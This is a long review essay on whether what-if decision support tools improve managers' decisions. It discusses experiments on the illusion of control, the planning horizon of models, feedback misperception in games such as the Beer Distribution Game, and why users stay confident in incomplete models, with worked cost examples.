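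In 1977 Steven Alter, an early researcher on decision support systems, sorted the systems into seven types according to how far their output could determine the decision. The types, which Konsynski and colleagues list, run from programs that only retrieve data, through accounting models and models that predict the effects of an action, to optimization models and "suggestion models". The shop owner's spreadsheet is an accounting model. The factory's decision rule, which specifies how many workers the player should employ, is a suggestion model. Researchers have called all of these decision support systems, so an experiment in which a "decision support system" improved decisions may have little to do with what-if analysis.

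Several of the successes came from tools that recommended decisions as well as answering questions. CALLPLAN calculated how to allocate the effort, and the Syntex model could find the best plan. One of the two spreadsheets in Affisco and Chanin's second attempt scheduled production and suggested maintenance budgets. Given these results and the huge savings that the factory's decision rule offered, recommendations probably account for many of the gains.

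Recommendations can't account for all of the gains, though. The tool in the experiment by van Bruggen and colleagues made no recommendations, and its users still gained market share. The ABB model made none either, but it wasn't a what-if tool, since people normally ran it once and read off the probabilities. Lilien and colleagues estimated that having the model improved results by about as much at ABB as at Syntex, relative to how widely the results varied. Still, the ABB model came close to making a recommendation, because once a pair had decided to pursue undecided customers, the probabilities showed which customers were undecided.

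The best test would be to give people the same model with and without its recommendations. *Management Support System Effectiveness* (Forgionne and Kohli, 2000) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers that came fairly close. Clinicians and administrators made strategic decisions for a simulated hospital, using either an ordinary decision support system or one that also included an expert system (a program that applies specialists' knowledge to a problem) and an information system for executives. The fuller system generally led to better decisions. Because it added both at once, though, the improvement might have come from the extra information and not from the expert system.

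### Relying on the tool or learning from it

Some advocates of decision support systems hoped that the tools would teach managers about their business as well as help with the decision at hand. In *Effectiveness of decision support systems* (1997), Barr and Sharda tested this by giving people a system and later taking it away. The improvement in their decisions should have lasted if they had learned from the system rather than just relied on it. Decisions improved with the system, but perhaps because people relied on it and not because they understood the problem better.

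In McIntyre's experiment, people with a model made more profit but were no better at predicting sales. In the ABB exercise, students with the model reported learning slightly less than those without it (3.48 against 3.73 on a five-point scale), though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Lilien and colleagues noted that people felt they learned more when they found the task complex, and the models made it seem simpler.

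People may learn more from building a model than from using one. Kasper (1985), in *The Effect of User-Developed DDS Applications of Forecasting Decision-Making Performance*, ran a business game in which everyone could use a modeling program but only some could save their models and develop them further. Those who could made significantly better forecasts of their own company's results. This suggests that they knew what to expect from their decisions, though it doesn't show that the decisions were good.

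Relying on a tool isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who uses an accurate model every month makes better decisions, even if they couldn't manage without it. But they may not notice when the model is wrong, as with the manager whose advertising estimate was half what it should have been.

### How mixed the record is

Kottemann and Remus (1987), who later worked with Davis on the factory experiments, concluded in *Evidence and principles of functional and dysfunctional DSS* that decision support systems had improved decision making in "disappointingly few cases". They suggested that formal decision aids may work less reliably than their designers assume, and that the way organizations actually make decisions may leave little room for them. In *An Evaluation of Empirical Research in Managerial Support Systems*, Benbasat and Nault (1990) reviewed studies from 1981 to 1988. They also found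 mixed results, according to Konsynski and colleagues, and called for a theory of how support affects performance.

Sharda, Barr and McDonnell reviewed the earlier laboratory experiments before running their own. By Konsynski and colleagues' count, the people with a system did better in six of the twelve, did worse in one and showed no significant improvement in five. (Lilien and colleagues count eleven experiments, with four showing no difference.)

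Six out of twelve is a better record than it sounds. If the systems had no effect, only about one experiment in forty would show a statistically significant gain, so six is far too many to put down to luck. Experiments with a few dozen people will also often miss a real benefit. The count could still be misleading if researchers tended not to publish failures, or if many of the experiments had flaws like the assignment by class section.

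Sharda and his coauthors thought that poor experiments might explain some of the failures. They complained that researchers often lacked a numerical measure of decision quality or measured performance only once, and that participants often had little understanding of the model and little chance to ask what-if questions. In one experiment, 43 sales and marketing staff had to ask trained assistants to run the program for them, so they probably asked few questions. Having the system made no significant difference to their performance or their confidence.

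Benefits credited to the computer may also come from the guidelines it presents. In a 1987 experiment by Cats-Baril and Huber, which Affisco and Chanin describe, students planned their careers by listing objectives and working out strategies to reach them. Those who followed a set of guidelines for doing this made better plans, and it didn't matter whether the guidelines were on a computer or on paper.

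## Whether the users' confidence was really an illusion of control

If what-if tools sometimes improve decisions, the people in the factory experiments may have had good reason to trust theirs. Davis and his coauthors called that trust an illusion of control, meaning that people misjudged how much the tool had helped, and that they did so because using it made them feel in control. The evidence for the misjudgment is much better than the evidence for this explanation of it.

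### How large a benefit the managers' experiment could have missed

In Davis and Kottemann's 1994 experiment, the 45 managers spent an average of $190,000 less with the tool than without it, but the difference was not significant. This is weaker evidence against the tool than it seems, because the managers' costs varied so widely. The standard deviations, which measure how far individual results typically fall from the average, were $6.7 million and $4.8 million, while the averages were under $3 million. Since costs in the game can't be negative, a few managers must have spent far more than the rest. A manager can easily do this, because hiring 200 extra workers in one period and laying them off in the next costs over $5 million.

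If each manager's two results were independent of each other, the standard error of the average saving, in millions of dollars, was

√((6.7² + 4.8²) ÷ 45) = 1.23

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the observed saving, so it runs from a loss of $2.3 million to a saving of $2.7 million. The managers' results are therefore compatible with a tool that raised costs by 80 percent or one that nearly eliminated them.

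The two results were probably correlated, since a good planner would tend to do well in both runs, and that correlation would make the estimate more precise. If it were 0.5, the interval would run from a loss of $1.6 million to a saving of $2.0 million, which still includes a two-thirds cut in costs.

If the tool really did halve costs, an experiment with 45 managers and results this variable would have had only about a one in five chance of finding a significant difference (or about one in three with the correlation of 0.5). Davis and Kottemann would have needed roughly 15,000 managers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real saving of $190,000.

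Their paper also gives two different t values for this comparison, .019 and .109. The t value is the difference divided by its standard error, and it has to reach about 2 to be significant. If the runs were independent, the averages and standard deviations give a t of about 0.15, which matches neither. All three values are far below 2, so the difference isn't significant whichever one is correct.

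A count of managers is more informative here than the average cost, because a few huge bills can't distort it. The run with the tool was cheaper for 26 of the 45 managers, or 58 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 43 to 71 percent. So the tool may have lowered costs for most managers, but it is unlikely to have done so for nearly all of them. Yet 39 of the 45, or 87 percent, thought it had helped.

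### Beliefs that did not follow results

Sixteen of the 19 managers who did worse with the tool (84 percent) believed it had helped them, which leaves 23 believers among the 26 who did better (88 percent). These rates are so close that the managers can hardly have based their opinion of the tool on their own costs.

This doesn't prove that all 16 were wrong. A manager who used the tool in the first run might have learned from it that sudden hiring is expensive, and then done even better in the second run without it. That manager would be right to give the tool some credit. But managers without such an explanation were about equally enthusiastic, and nothing in their costs justified it, so their confidence was unfounded, though not necessarily false.

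The students' failure to appreciate the decision rule is harder to explain away. The difference in cost was fourteenfold, too large for any plausible amount of luck to hide from an experimenter, but the students who saw no comparison missed it.

People outside the factory experiments also misjudged their tools, though not always by overrating them. The marketing students tested by van Bruggen and colleagues gave similar ratings to an accurate tool and a much less accurate one. In the ABB exercise, people gained a lot from a model without becoming significantly more satisfied with their decisions. People may simply give any sensible-looking tool a fairly good rating, however much it helps them. They would then overrate a useless tool and underrate an excellent one, even without any feeling of control.

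*The effect of decision support systems on managerial performance and decision confidence* (Melone, McGuire and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment whose results are also less clear-cut than those of the factory studies. People managed a company's liquid assets for 24 periods with the help of graphs, and half of them had the option of using a what-if tool. The experimenters measured confidence in four ways at eight points in the game. In general, the people with the tool neither performed significantly better nor were significantly more confident than those without it.

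However, the best-performing quarter of the people with the tool were more confident than the best-performing quarter of those without it, and the worst-performing quarters differed in the same way. Davis and his coauthors would have predicted the extra confidence of the worst quarter with the tool. But these comparisons are between small groups that the experimenters could form only after seeing the results, so they need repeating before anyone relies on them.

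Melone and colleagues also found that both groups looked more overconfident on rating scales than on questions about how often something would happen. This makes sense because a confidence rating of 6 out of 7 doesn't clearly predict any particular result, while an experimenter can check someone's prediction that they will be right in 18 periods out of 24. Rating scales can therefore exaggerate how overconfident people are, although this alone can't explain a difference between people with a tool and people without one.

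### Typing, imagining and building

In 1996 Davis and colleagues suggested that the factory planners' confidence came from both typing in the scenarios and seeing the results. The case for typing rested on Langer's work on involvement. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes a lottery Langer used to test the effect of involvement. Some people learned the three numbers on their ticket one at a time over successive days, and others learned all three at once. Langer then offered to exchange the ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Of the people who had learned their numbers gradually, 64 percent kept the original ticket, compared with 32 percent of the others. The people who had learned their numbers gradually were also more confident of winning.

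The argument was that seeing simulated results makes success easier to imagine. An unaided planner sees no simulated results, and a person following a decision rule sees at most one. This could explain both why students failed to appreciate the rule and why managers overrated the tool.

The two explanations predict different results for the four groups in the experiment that Davis and colleagues designed:

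| Types the inputs | Sees the results | More confident if typing matters | More confident if imagining success matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They planned to run it in the summer of 1996 but don't appear to have published any results. Even a clear result would not have settled whether the users' confidence was an illusion, because the people who saw the model's predictions would also have learned something about the decision and might have had good reason to become more confident. The proposal included no measure of decision quality to show whether the extra confidence was mistaken.

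Two years later, *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control* (Kahai, Solieri and Felo, 1998) reported a laboratory experiment that came closer to testing Langer's ideas with decision support systems. People expected more success when they had taken an active part in building the model and entering the data, when they were familiar with the decision and with running the model, and when the problem was presented in a way that favored the same option as the formal solution. Their performance did not change in any of these cases.

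This is the best direct evidence for the illusion-of-control explanation, because the experimenters studied what people did with the system and not just whether they had one. Its main weakness, which the managers' experiment shares, is that finding no link with performance doesn't show that there was none, especially if performance varied a lot for other reasons. Also, someone who helps to build a model knows what assumptions went into it, which is a good reason to trust it a little more.

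The people who expected more success were also happier with the system, in a better mood and less inclined to think further before making the final decision. If they did want to do more work, they tended to prefer refining the model they had to creating another one. In the shop owner's case, this would mean adjusting the rent and the unit cost again without ever adding a formula for how customers respond to the price. (The experiment doesn't show that high expectations cause people to stop thinking. People who believe they have found a good answer will naturally expect it to work and see less reason to continue.)

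Kahai and colleagues, like Langer, defined an illusion of control in terms of expected success. Involvement could raise a person's expectations without making them feel in control, for instance because they had put in a lot of effort and wanted it to be worthwhile. Involvement might also change what people do without changing their expectations.

Martinez, Bonnefon and Hoskens (2009), in *Active Involvement, not Illusory Control, increases Risk Taking in a Gambling Game*, found just that. They gave 100 psychology students 60 chips each to bet on drawing a white ball from one of three urns. The urns had different proportions of white balls, but the payouts were set so that a bet on any urn would break even on average. Some students chose the urn, and others had to accept the dealer's choice, which copied the choices of the previous player who had been free to choose. Separately, some students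 drew the ball themselves and others watched the dealer draw it.

Before playing, the students said how many chips they expected to finish with. Those who could choose the urn expected to finish with more, but they didn't bet more. Those who drew the ball bet more, but they didn't expect to win more. When the experimenters asked directly, 58 of the 100 thought that choosing the urn would improve their chances of a prize, and only 14 thought that drawing the ball would. (The 58 had a point. Only the players with the most chips were eligible for the prize, so it could pay to choose a riskier urn.)

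Drawing a ball takes a second and teaches the player nothing, so it is a poor proxy for building a model. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring people's beliefs from their behavior. A manager may keep using a what-if tool because they enjoy it, or may commit more to a plan after working on it personally, without overestimating the plan's chances of success.

### What choosing does to confidence

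A person using a what-if tool also chooses which plans to try. Langer's best-known evidence on choice came from a lottery in which people who had picked their own ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it back, while people who had been handed one wanted $1.96. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people to test whether choosing makes people think they are more likely to succeed.

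They pointed out that a high selling price need not mean high confidence. The tickets had pictures of football players on them, so people who chose may simply have picked a player they liked. Or they may have dreaded giving up a ticket they had chosen and then seeing it win.

In their first seven experiments, people either chose or received numbers or colors in a lottery. The choosers did not feel more likely to win, and they did not bet more when they could. In the next two, people who could choose among identical-looking chocolates did not expect to enjoy theirs more. The samples were large enough to rule out all but small effects. In one lottery with 794 people, choosers and non-choosers rated their chances at 5.49 and 5.45 on a nine-point scale.

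To check whether the questions were just too crude to detect an illusion, Klusowski and colleagues ran a lottery in which some numbers really were better than others, with chances of winning from 10 to 60 percent. Choosers bet 25 cents on average and non-choosers bet 20 cents. When every number had the same chance, both groups bet 18 cents, so choosing made people bolder only when it gave them some control.

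The experimenters finally found a difference when they hid a prize in one of several identical boxes and asked for the exact probability of winning. With three boxes, choosers gave their own box a 35.6 percent chance on average, while non-choosers gave theirs 32.1 percent. Most people gave the correct answer of a third, so a minority produced the whole difference.

Klusowski and colleagues suspected that this minority had favored one box from the start. Suppose a quarter of people think the middle box has a 50 percent chance and the other two have 25 percent each, while everyone else thinks the three boxes are equally likely. If the people in that quarter can choose, they will take the middle box and report 50 percent. If an experimenter assigns boxes at random, they will get the middle box a third of the time, and their average answer will be 33.3 percent. Across everyone, choosers will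 average 37.5 percent and non-choosers 33.3 percent, even though choosing hasn't changed anyone's estimate for any box.

The last two experiments tested this by asking some people about the boxes before anyone had chosen. About a quarter to a third of the participants in each experiment thought the boxes had unequal chances, even though the experimenters had told them the chances were equal. People who had just chosen a box did not give their favorite box a higher probability than people who had yet to choose.

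Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the final experiment in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* with 3,064 people. The share who gave the boxes unequal chances was 22.0 percent after choosing a box, 22.2 percent after receiving one at random and 20.7 percent before either. Their statistical analysis favored the conclusion that choice has no effect, which is a stronger result than failing to find an effect. People with superstitious beliefs, such as the belief that horoscopes are right too often for coincidence, were more likely to think the boxes had unequal chances.

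Clark and Wohl accepted that the act of choosing changes very little, but wondered whether Klusowski and colleagues had attacked a straw man, since lottery players choose family birthdays because those numbers already seem special to them, and choice was only one of the four features Langer had identified. Another early finding has held up better. In *Heads I win, tails it's chance* (1975), Langer and Jane Roth found that people who did well early in a series of coin tosses thought they were better at predicting them. According to FORRT's page on attempts to repeat the study, other researchers reproduced the result online in 2022, though the effect was smaller than they expected.

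The new experiments weaken the idea that what-if users become overconfident just because they pick the inputs themselves. They don't affect the evidence that the managers misjudged the tool, which is the mismatch between the managers' beliefs and their costs. They also don't show whether building a model, typing in data or getting used to a system makes people overconfident. Klusowski and colleagues said they had not tested active involvement or familiarity, two of the features that raised expectations in the experiment by Kahai and colleagues.

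Their point about earlier beliefs also applies to the tool. Managers who had used spreadsheets for years may have already believed that what-if analysis helps before they played the factory game. If so, their experience in the game failed to change this belief rather than creating it. An experimenter could find out by asking people what they expect of the tool before they use it.

### How much control the planners had

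Unlike Langer's lottery players, the factory planners had a great deal of influence over their results, as the savings available from the decision rule show. A student who felt in control of the factory's costs was right, but it was a mistake to think that a what-if tool was enough to use that control well.

Clark and Wohl make a similar distinction within gambling. Poker players and sports bettors often overestimate their skill, but skill does affect their results, so their sense of control isn't wholly illusory.

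There is even some evidence that people who have a lot of control underestimate it. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) reported this from three studies in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*. The paper calls for some caution because Moore wrote that Gino had handled all the data files, on its page at Many Co-Authors, where Gino's coauthors can record who handled the data. Moore also reported that a direct replication of the second study largely agreed with the original.

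### Becoming too sure without feeling in control

A person can also become overconfident in a plan just by comparing several and taking the best. Klusowski and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova, who showed that people seem overoptimistic about what they choose partly because they tend to choose the options they already overestimate. The same thing happens with a spreadsheet. Suppose the shop owner compares several promotions, each of which would really earn $1,000, and the prediction for each has its own random error with a standard deviation of $200. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best-looking promotion will on average show these profits:

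| Promotions compared | Predicted profit of the best-looking one | True profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 3 | $1,169 | $1,000 |
| 10 | $1,308 | $1,000 |
| 50 | $1,450 | $1,000 |

The owner is too optimistic because the promotion that comes out best is usually one whose error happened to be favorable, and running more queries makes this worse. The owner would be just as optimistic if an assistant typed all the queries. This bias probably matters less in the factory game, where the program calculated costs exactly and the main source of error was the player's guess about orders, which affected every plan. It also explains why people would overrate a plan, which is different from overrating the tool.

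Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025), in *When deciding creates overconfidence*, argue that people distort information while making a decision, and that this bias is a source of overconfidence in its own right. An owner leaning toward $11 might treat a good result at that price as confirmation and a bad one as an unlikely scenario. Each what-if query would give the owner another opportunity to do this, but so would each page of a consultant's report.

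*Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) proposes that confidence depends heavily on how people evaluate unknown or missing evidence. This would explain a lot about users' confidence in what-if analysis, because a model produces definite results for everything it includes and none for what it leaves out, such as how the shop owner's customers would react to a higher price.

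## Whether the model shows the consequences that matter

If a model of a factory calculates only the current period's cost, it shows hiring only as an expense and leaves out the goods the new workers will make in every later period. Kottemann and Remus (1992), in *The effect of planning horizon on the effectiveness of what-if analysis*, tested how much this matters by comparing a group with a single-period what-if model, a group with a multi-period one, and a control group with no model.

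In the long run, people with the multi-period model did significantly better than people with the one-period model. Both groups beat the control group in the short run, but the control group beat them both in the long run. Kottemann and Remus had expected the planning horizon to matter, but the control group's long-run success surprised them.

If a tool lowers early costs and raises later ones, total costs can change little. The small difference in the 45 managers' totals could therefore be the net result of two larger effects in opposite directions.

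### A cheap choice that becomes expensive

Suppose orders rise as in Zakaria and colleagues' version of the factory game, but by exactly 100 units each period, so the player can forecast them perfectly. Costs follow Davis and Kottemann's formula. The factory starts with 441 workers, enough to make 2,500 units in normal hours, and the ideal stock of 320 units, and customers then order 2,600 units.

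Because the costs are all squares, the cheapest way to supply the extra 100 units this period is a mix of stock, overtime and hiring. If G is the number of units by which the stock would fall below 320 without any hiring or overtime, the lowest possible cost for the period is

G² ÷ (1/0.02 + 1/0.8 + 5.67²/64.3) = G² ÷ (50 + 1.25 + 0.5) = G² ÷ 51.75

The mix is in the proportions 50 to 1.25 to 0.5, so about 97 percent of the gap comes from stock, 2 percent from overtime and 1 percent from hiring. In the first period G is 100, so the cost is $193. Making all 2,600 units in normal hours would mean hiring 17.6 workers, at a cost of about $20,000.

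With a one-period model, a player who asks enough what-if questions will find the $193 plan or something close to it. The table compares a player who makes the cheapest choice in every period with one who always hires 17.6 workers. (Both can hire fractions of a worker, and negative stock means that the factory owes customers goods it hasn't made.)

| Period | Orders | Stock after the cheapest choice | Cost of the cheapest choice | Cost of hiring to meet orders |
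|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 | 223 | $193 | $20,000 |
| 2 | 2,700 | 34 | $1,689 | $20,000 |
| 3 | 2,800 | −242 | $6,542 | $20,000 |
| 4 | 2,900 | −600 | $17,539 | $20,000 |
| 5 | 3,000 | −1,034 | $37,974 | $20,000 |
| 6 | 3,100 | −1,537 | $71,401 | $20,000 |
| Total for 24 periods | | | $31.8 million | $480,000 |

An experimenter who stopped after five periods would find the first player ahead by about $36,000. After a sixth period, that player would be $15,000 behind, and by the end of the game the cheapest choices would have cost 66 times as much as steady hiring.

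Nobody would really keep this up for 24 periods, since by then the factory would owe its customers 13,700 units. But changing course is expensive. By period 7 the factory is 115 workers short of what it needs to fill that period's orders in normal hours, and hiring them all at once would cost $843,000. Even without the cost of the backlog, that is more than the other player spends in the whole game.

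In this example, the one-period model predicts a cost of $193, and the factory incurs exactly that. A player who judged the model by comparing its predictions with the results would correctly conclude that it was perfectly accurate.

A multi-period model helps only if its horizon is long enough. Suppose the player compares two simple plans: keeping 441 workers and letting the stock run down, or hiring 17.6 workers every period. The model's advice depends on how many periods it adds up:

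| Periods in the model | Total cost of never hiring | Total cost of hiring to meet orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $9,200 | $60,000 |
| 5 | $74,200 | $100,000 |
| 6 | $162,400 | $120,000 |
| 12 | $3.7 million | $240,000 |

With a five-period model, never hiring still looks better. This is one possible reason the control group beat even the people with the multi-period model. Another is that a multi-period model needs a forecast of orders for each period, so a bad guess about the trend can distort the whole comparison. An experiment that varied the horizon and gave some people the correct forecasts could distinguish these explanations.

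Near the end of the game, a short horizon is an advantage. A player who knows that nothing after period 24 counts can save about $26,000 by hiring steadily for 19 periods and then stopping.

### Short-sighted players and players who track demand

Davis and Kottemann described players like these two in their second 1994 experiment, with MBA students. Short-sighted players tried to keep the current period's cost down, while demand-tracking players changed the workforce to follow orders. Tracking demand doesn't require a what-if tool, which suggests how people without one could do better over a long game. If the control group's planners hired when orders rose, they would have avoided the trap in the first table without knowing it existed.

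Tracking demand works well here only because orders rise smoothly. If orders instead alternated between 2,400 and 2,600, a player who tracked them would hire 35 people, lay them off in the next period and hire them again, at a cost of $80,000 each time. Keeping the workforce at 441 would cost $200 in one period and nothing in the next, because the stock would fall by 100 units and then recover.

With these orders, a one-period model would help the player avoid a very expensive habit. The same what-if tool is harmful when orders keep rising and useful when they fluctuate around a steady level. An experimenter who tested it with only one of these patterns could easily draw the wrong conclusion about what-if analysis in general.

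### How a tool can improve one result and worsen another

What-if analysis helps people find plans that score well on the measure the model calculates. Whether those plans are good overall depends on how that measure relates to the consequences the model leaves out.

In the factory with rising orders, the two conflict. An unaided planner might hire five people in the first period as a rough compromise. With a one-period what-if model, the same planner would see that hiring five people costs about $1,700 and hiring nobody about $195, and would probably hire nobody. That saves about $1,500 now but leaves the factory five workers further behind in every later period. Asking more what-if questions makes this worse, because a more thorough search gets closer to the plan with the lowest immediate cost.

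The manager who entered only half the true effect of advertising had a similar problem, because the lost sales came later. But some omissions are harmless. If a plan that is cheap this period also tends to be cheap in the long run, a one-period model will usually lead to a good plan, although it will underestimate the total benefit.

An incomplete model also does more damage because people often neglect delayed consequences, even when they have all the information they need to work them out. The factory planner may know that orders will be higher next period but not consider this when looking at the $193 figure.

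### Delays and side effects

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, studied this with the Beer Distribution Game, which business students at MIT and many other places had played for nearly three decades. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships beer to the customer below and orders more from the supplier above, except the factory, which brews its own. Players pay 50 cents a week for each case in stock and a dollar for each case they owe a customer. New beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. Retail customers buy four cases a week until week 5, when they switch to eight and stay there.

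Sterman analyzed eleven rounds of the Beer Distribution Game with 44 players, who ranged from undergraduates to senior executives. The teams' costs averaged ten times what a simple ordering rule could have achieved with the same information. Players typically ran out of beer, ordered far too much and then had more stock than they could sell. The swings in orders grew from retailer to factory, where orders peaked at 32 cases a week on average, although retail customers never bought more than eight.

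The players' main mistake was to ignore beer already on its way. Sterman compared this to a diner who, still hungry, orders another dinner each time the waiter walks past. He fitted an ordering rule to each player's decisions and estimated that, on average, they took account of only about a third of the beer on order. One factory player took account of none. That player ordered two-thirds of the missing stock three weeks in a row before any of it arrived, for a total of twice the amount needed. The player's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and the stock later reached 69 cases.

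A what-if model that covered only the current week would be useless in the beer game. Orders never arrive in the week they are placed, so the predicted cost would be the same for an order of four cases or four hundred. A model that tracked the beer on order over the next month would show the surplus that the larger order would cause.

After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what they thought retail customers had ordered. Most drew a large rise followed by a fall, and some didn't believe the true figures when they saw them. Many said they had felt helpless. This is something like the opposite of an illusion of control, since their own orders had caused most of the swings they blamed on customers. The short-sighted factory player could make the same mistake and blame rising orders for costs that rise every period, even though another player facing the same orders pays a constant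 $20,000 a period.

The beer game is hectic, and each player depends on three others who may also be making mistakes. But *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) reports similar problems in a quieter experiment, where people played alone with perfect information and no time limit. Each player ran an industry that makes capital goods such as machinery. Some of the industry's orders come from itself, because it needs machinery to expand. A player who responds to high demand by expanding therefore increases demand further, until the expansion is complete and those orders disappear. Players underestimated the delay before new capacity arrived and took little notice of the demand they were creating.

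Sterman called this kind of mistake a misperception of feedback. Feedback here means a decision's effect on the conditions the decision maker faces later, which is different from outcome feedback. To show that feedback caused the mistake, and not just the difficulty of an unfamiliar game, an experimenter has to vary the feedback and keep everything else the same.

In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, Paich and Sterman (1992) had 122 MIT students each launch a new product and set its price and the company's production capacity every quarter for ten simulated years. Recent buyers told other people about the product, so sales grew quickly until almost everyone who wanted one had it. After that, the company could sell only replacements. Low prices and rapid expansion made the boom faster and the collapse deeper. The experimenters varied how much buyers spread the word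 and how often they needed a replacement.

They compared the students with a simple rule that assumed recent sales growth would continue and set the price at 25 percent above cost. The rule had no idea that the market would fill up, yet it earned more than the students in 87 percent of the games. The students did worst, even relative to the rule, when the feedback was strong:

| Market | Students' average profit | Profit from the simple rule |
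|---|---|---|
| Little word of mouth, frequent replacement | $605 million | $922 million |
| Strong word of mouth, infrequent replacement | −$121 million | $229 million |

With practice, the students' average profit rose from 13 percent of the rule's profit in their first game to 63 percent in their fifth, but the improvement was no greater in markets with strong feedback. Paich and Sterman found that the students increasingly relied on the sales levels they remembered from earlier games. Those memories are useful when the next market is about the same size as the last one, but they don't help anyone predict a boom and bust in a different market.

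The evidence on side effects is more consistent than the evidence on delays. *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989) varied both the strength and the delay of the feedback from people's decisions. People performed worse when the feedback was stronger, but Diehl could not show that a longer delay had the same effect.

The way the games presented information may also have been part of the problem. Atkins, Wood and Rutgers suggested in *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* that tables of figures overload people and make it hard to picture how the system works. In their inventory task, people who saw graphs did better than people who saw tables, although those with tables showed stronger signs of learning. Poor displays can't easily explain all of Paich and Sterman's results, because their students could graph the full history of any variable at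 any time. The comparison between strong and weak feedback also used the same display.

### What coverage explains about the earlier experiments

A model's coverage is the set of consequences it calculates. Differences in coverage can reconcile much of the evidence for what-if tools with the evidence against them. In van Bruggen and colleagues' marketing simulation, the tool predicted sales, which are closely related to the market share users were trying to increase, and its users did well. Advertising carry-over is a delayed consequence, of the kind people tend to neglect. It may have spoiled people's results with ADBUDG, and it was absent from McIntyre's experiment.

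These experiments also differed in other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. The study by Kottemann and Remus is better evidence because they deliberately varied the horizon, and people with the longer one did better in the long run. But even they did worse in the long run than people with no model, so better coverage isn't enough to make a model helpful. Coverage is also different from accuracy. The shop owner's spreadsheet includes sales volume, but the number may be wrong. The one-period factory model calculates this period's cost perfectly but leaves out the next period's.

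The two views therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. A what-if tool can improve decisions when it shows the consequences that matter, but it can make them worse when it draws attention to the wrong ones.

### Confidence in an incomplete model

In Melone and colleagues' experiment, both the best and the worst performers with a what-if tool were more confident than their counterparts without one. This gives little reason to expect that people will become less confident when a model leaves out something important, which would help them correct for the omission themselves.

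Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, tested whether people notice that they are missing information. They asked 1,261 people whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another school. Some read an article with three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The others read a version with the neutral point and only one side's three arguments.

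People who had read only one side felt as adequately informed and as competent to decide as people who had read both. But about 88 percent of those who had read only the case for merging recommended it, compared with 55 percent of those who had read both cases and about 23 percent of those who had read only the case for staying separate.

The people with half the arguments were also more confident, averaging 71 out of 100 against 65 for the people with all of them. When some of the first group then read the other half, their confidence fell to 67. The shorter articles contained no arguments against the favored choice, and it's easier to feel sure when all the evidence points the same way, so this doesn't show that having less information makes people confident in general. But a one-period factory model is one-sided in the same way, because it includes the full cost of hiring and almost none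 of the benefit.

People may underestimate what a model leaves out even when they are reminded that something is missing. Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches, often with a last branch for all other causes. *Fault Trees*, a study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein reprinted in a 2012 collection, found that both students and experienced garage mechanics were insensitive to what a tree left out. If an experimenter removes some branches, people should add the chance of a failure from those causes to the last branch. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) reports that they add only part of it, partly because they have trouble thinking of the missing causes.

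A what-if model usually has no branch for "all other consequences". Users can sometimes tell from the results that something is missing, as when a one-week model of the beer game predicts the same cost for every order. The factory player can't tell, because the one-period model predicts a different, correct cost for every change in hiring.

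## Whether feedback or guidance corrects the confidence

People see the results of the choice they made but seldom learn what the alternative would have produced, so a factory player who can't tell from the screen that a model leaves something out may not learn it from the results either. Einhorn and Hogarth (1978), in *Confidence in Judgment*, used this gap in feedback to help explain why people stay so confident in judgment that is often wrong.

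Their later review, *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), gives the example of an employer who never finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and 60 of them would do well. An employer whose interviews are no better than chance will hire about 12 good employees and may take this as a sign of decent judgment. If training then raises the recruits' success rate to 80 percent, the employer will see 16 good hires and may credit the interviews. The employer won't learn that about 48 of the 80 rejected applicants would also have done well.

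Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of this process and found a wide range of conditions in which people could learn to be overconfident in poor judgment and stay that way. Memory adds to the problem because people tend to remember how many times something happened, not the share of opportunities in which it happened. To work out the share, they would also have to keep track of the times it didn't happen. A manager may remember ten good plans that came out of a what-if tool but not know how many bad ones did.

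A manager can test a what-if tool by making some decisions without it, but a manager who believes in the tool will see that as a waste. *Behavioral Decision Theory* describes a similar problem for a waiter who gives better service to customers who look like generous tippers. They do tip well, but perhaps only because of the service. To test the hunch about who tips generously, the waiter would have to serve some of these customers badly and lose money if the hunch was right.

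Some people do learn from experience. Plous (1993), in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, cites evidence that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters, who all get regular feedback, show little or no overconfidence. Weather forecasters are unusually well placed to learn because their forecasts don't affect the weather, so they can check every forecast against what happened. An experimenter can give other people much the same advantage by showing them the results they would normally miss.

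### Showing planners what they could have saved

In Davis and Kottemann's 1994 experiment, managers hardly changed their opinions of the what-if tool after getting feedback on their costs with and without it. The number who rated the tool as helpful fell from 39 of the 45 to 36. Among the 19 who had done worse with it, the number fell from 16 to 14.

That leaves 22 believers among the 26 who had done better, down from 23. The managers' opinions therefore matched their results slightly better after the feedback, but the total shift was only three people.

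One comparison shouldn't change many minds, though. Suppose a manager is 80 percent sure that the tool helps. Suppose also that a helpful tool produces the cheaper of two runs 65 percent of the time, and a useless one does so half the time. If the run with the tool turns out to be the more expensive one, the manager should now be

(0.8 × 0.35) ÷ (0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 74 percent

sure that it helps. It would take four such results in a row to bring the manager below 50 percent. The managers had little reason for their high opinion of the tool to begin with, but once they held it, keeping it after one bad result was not especially stubborn.

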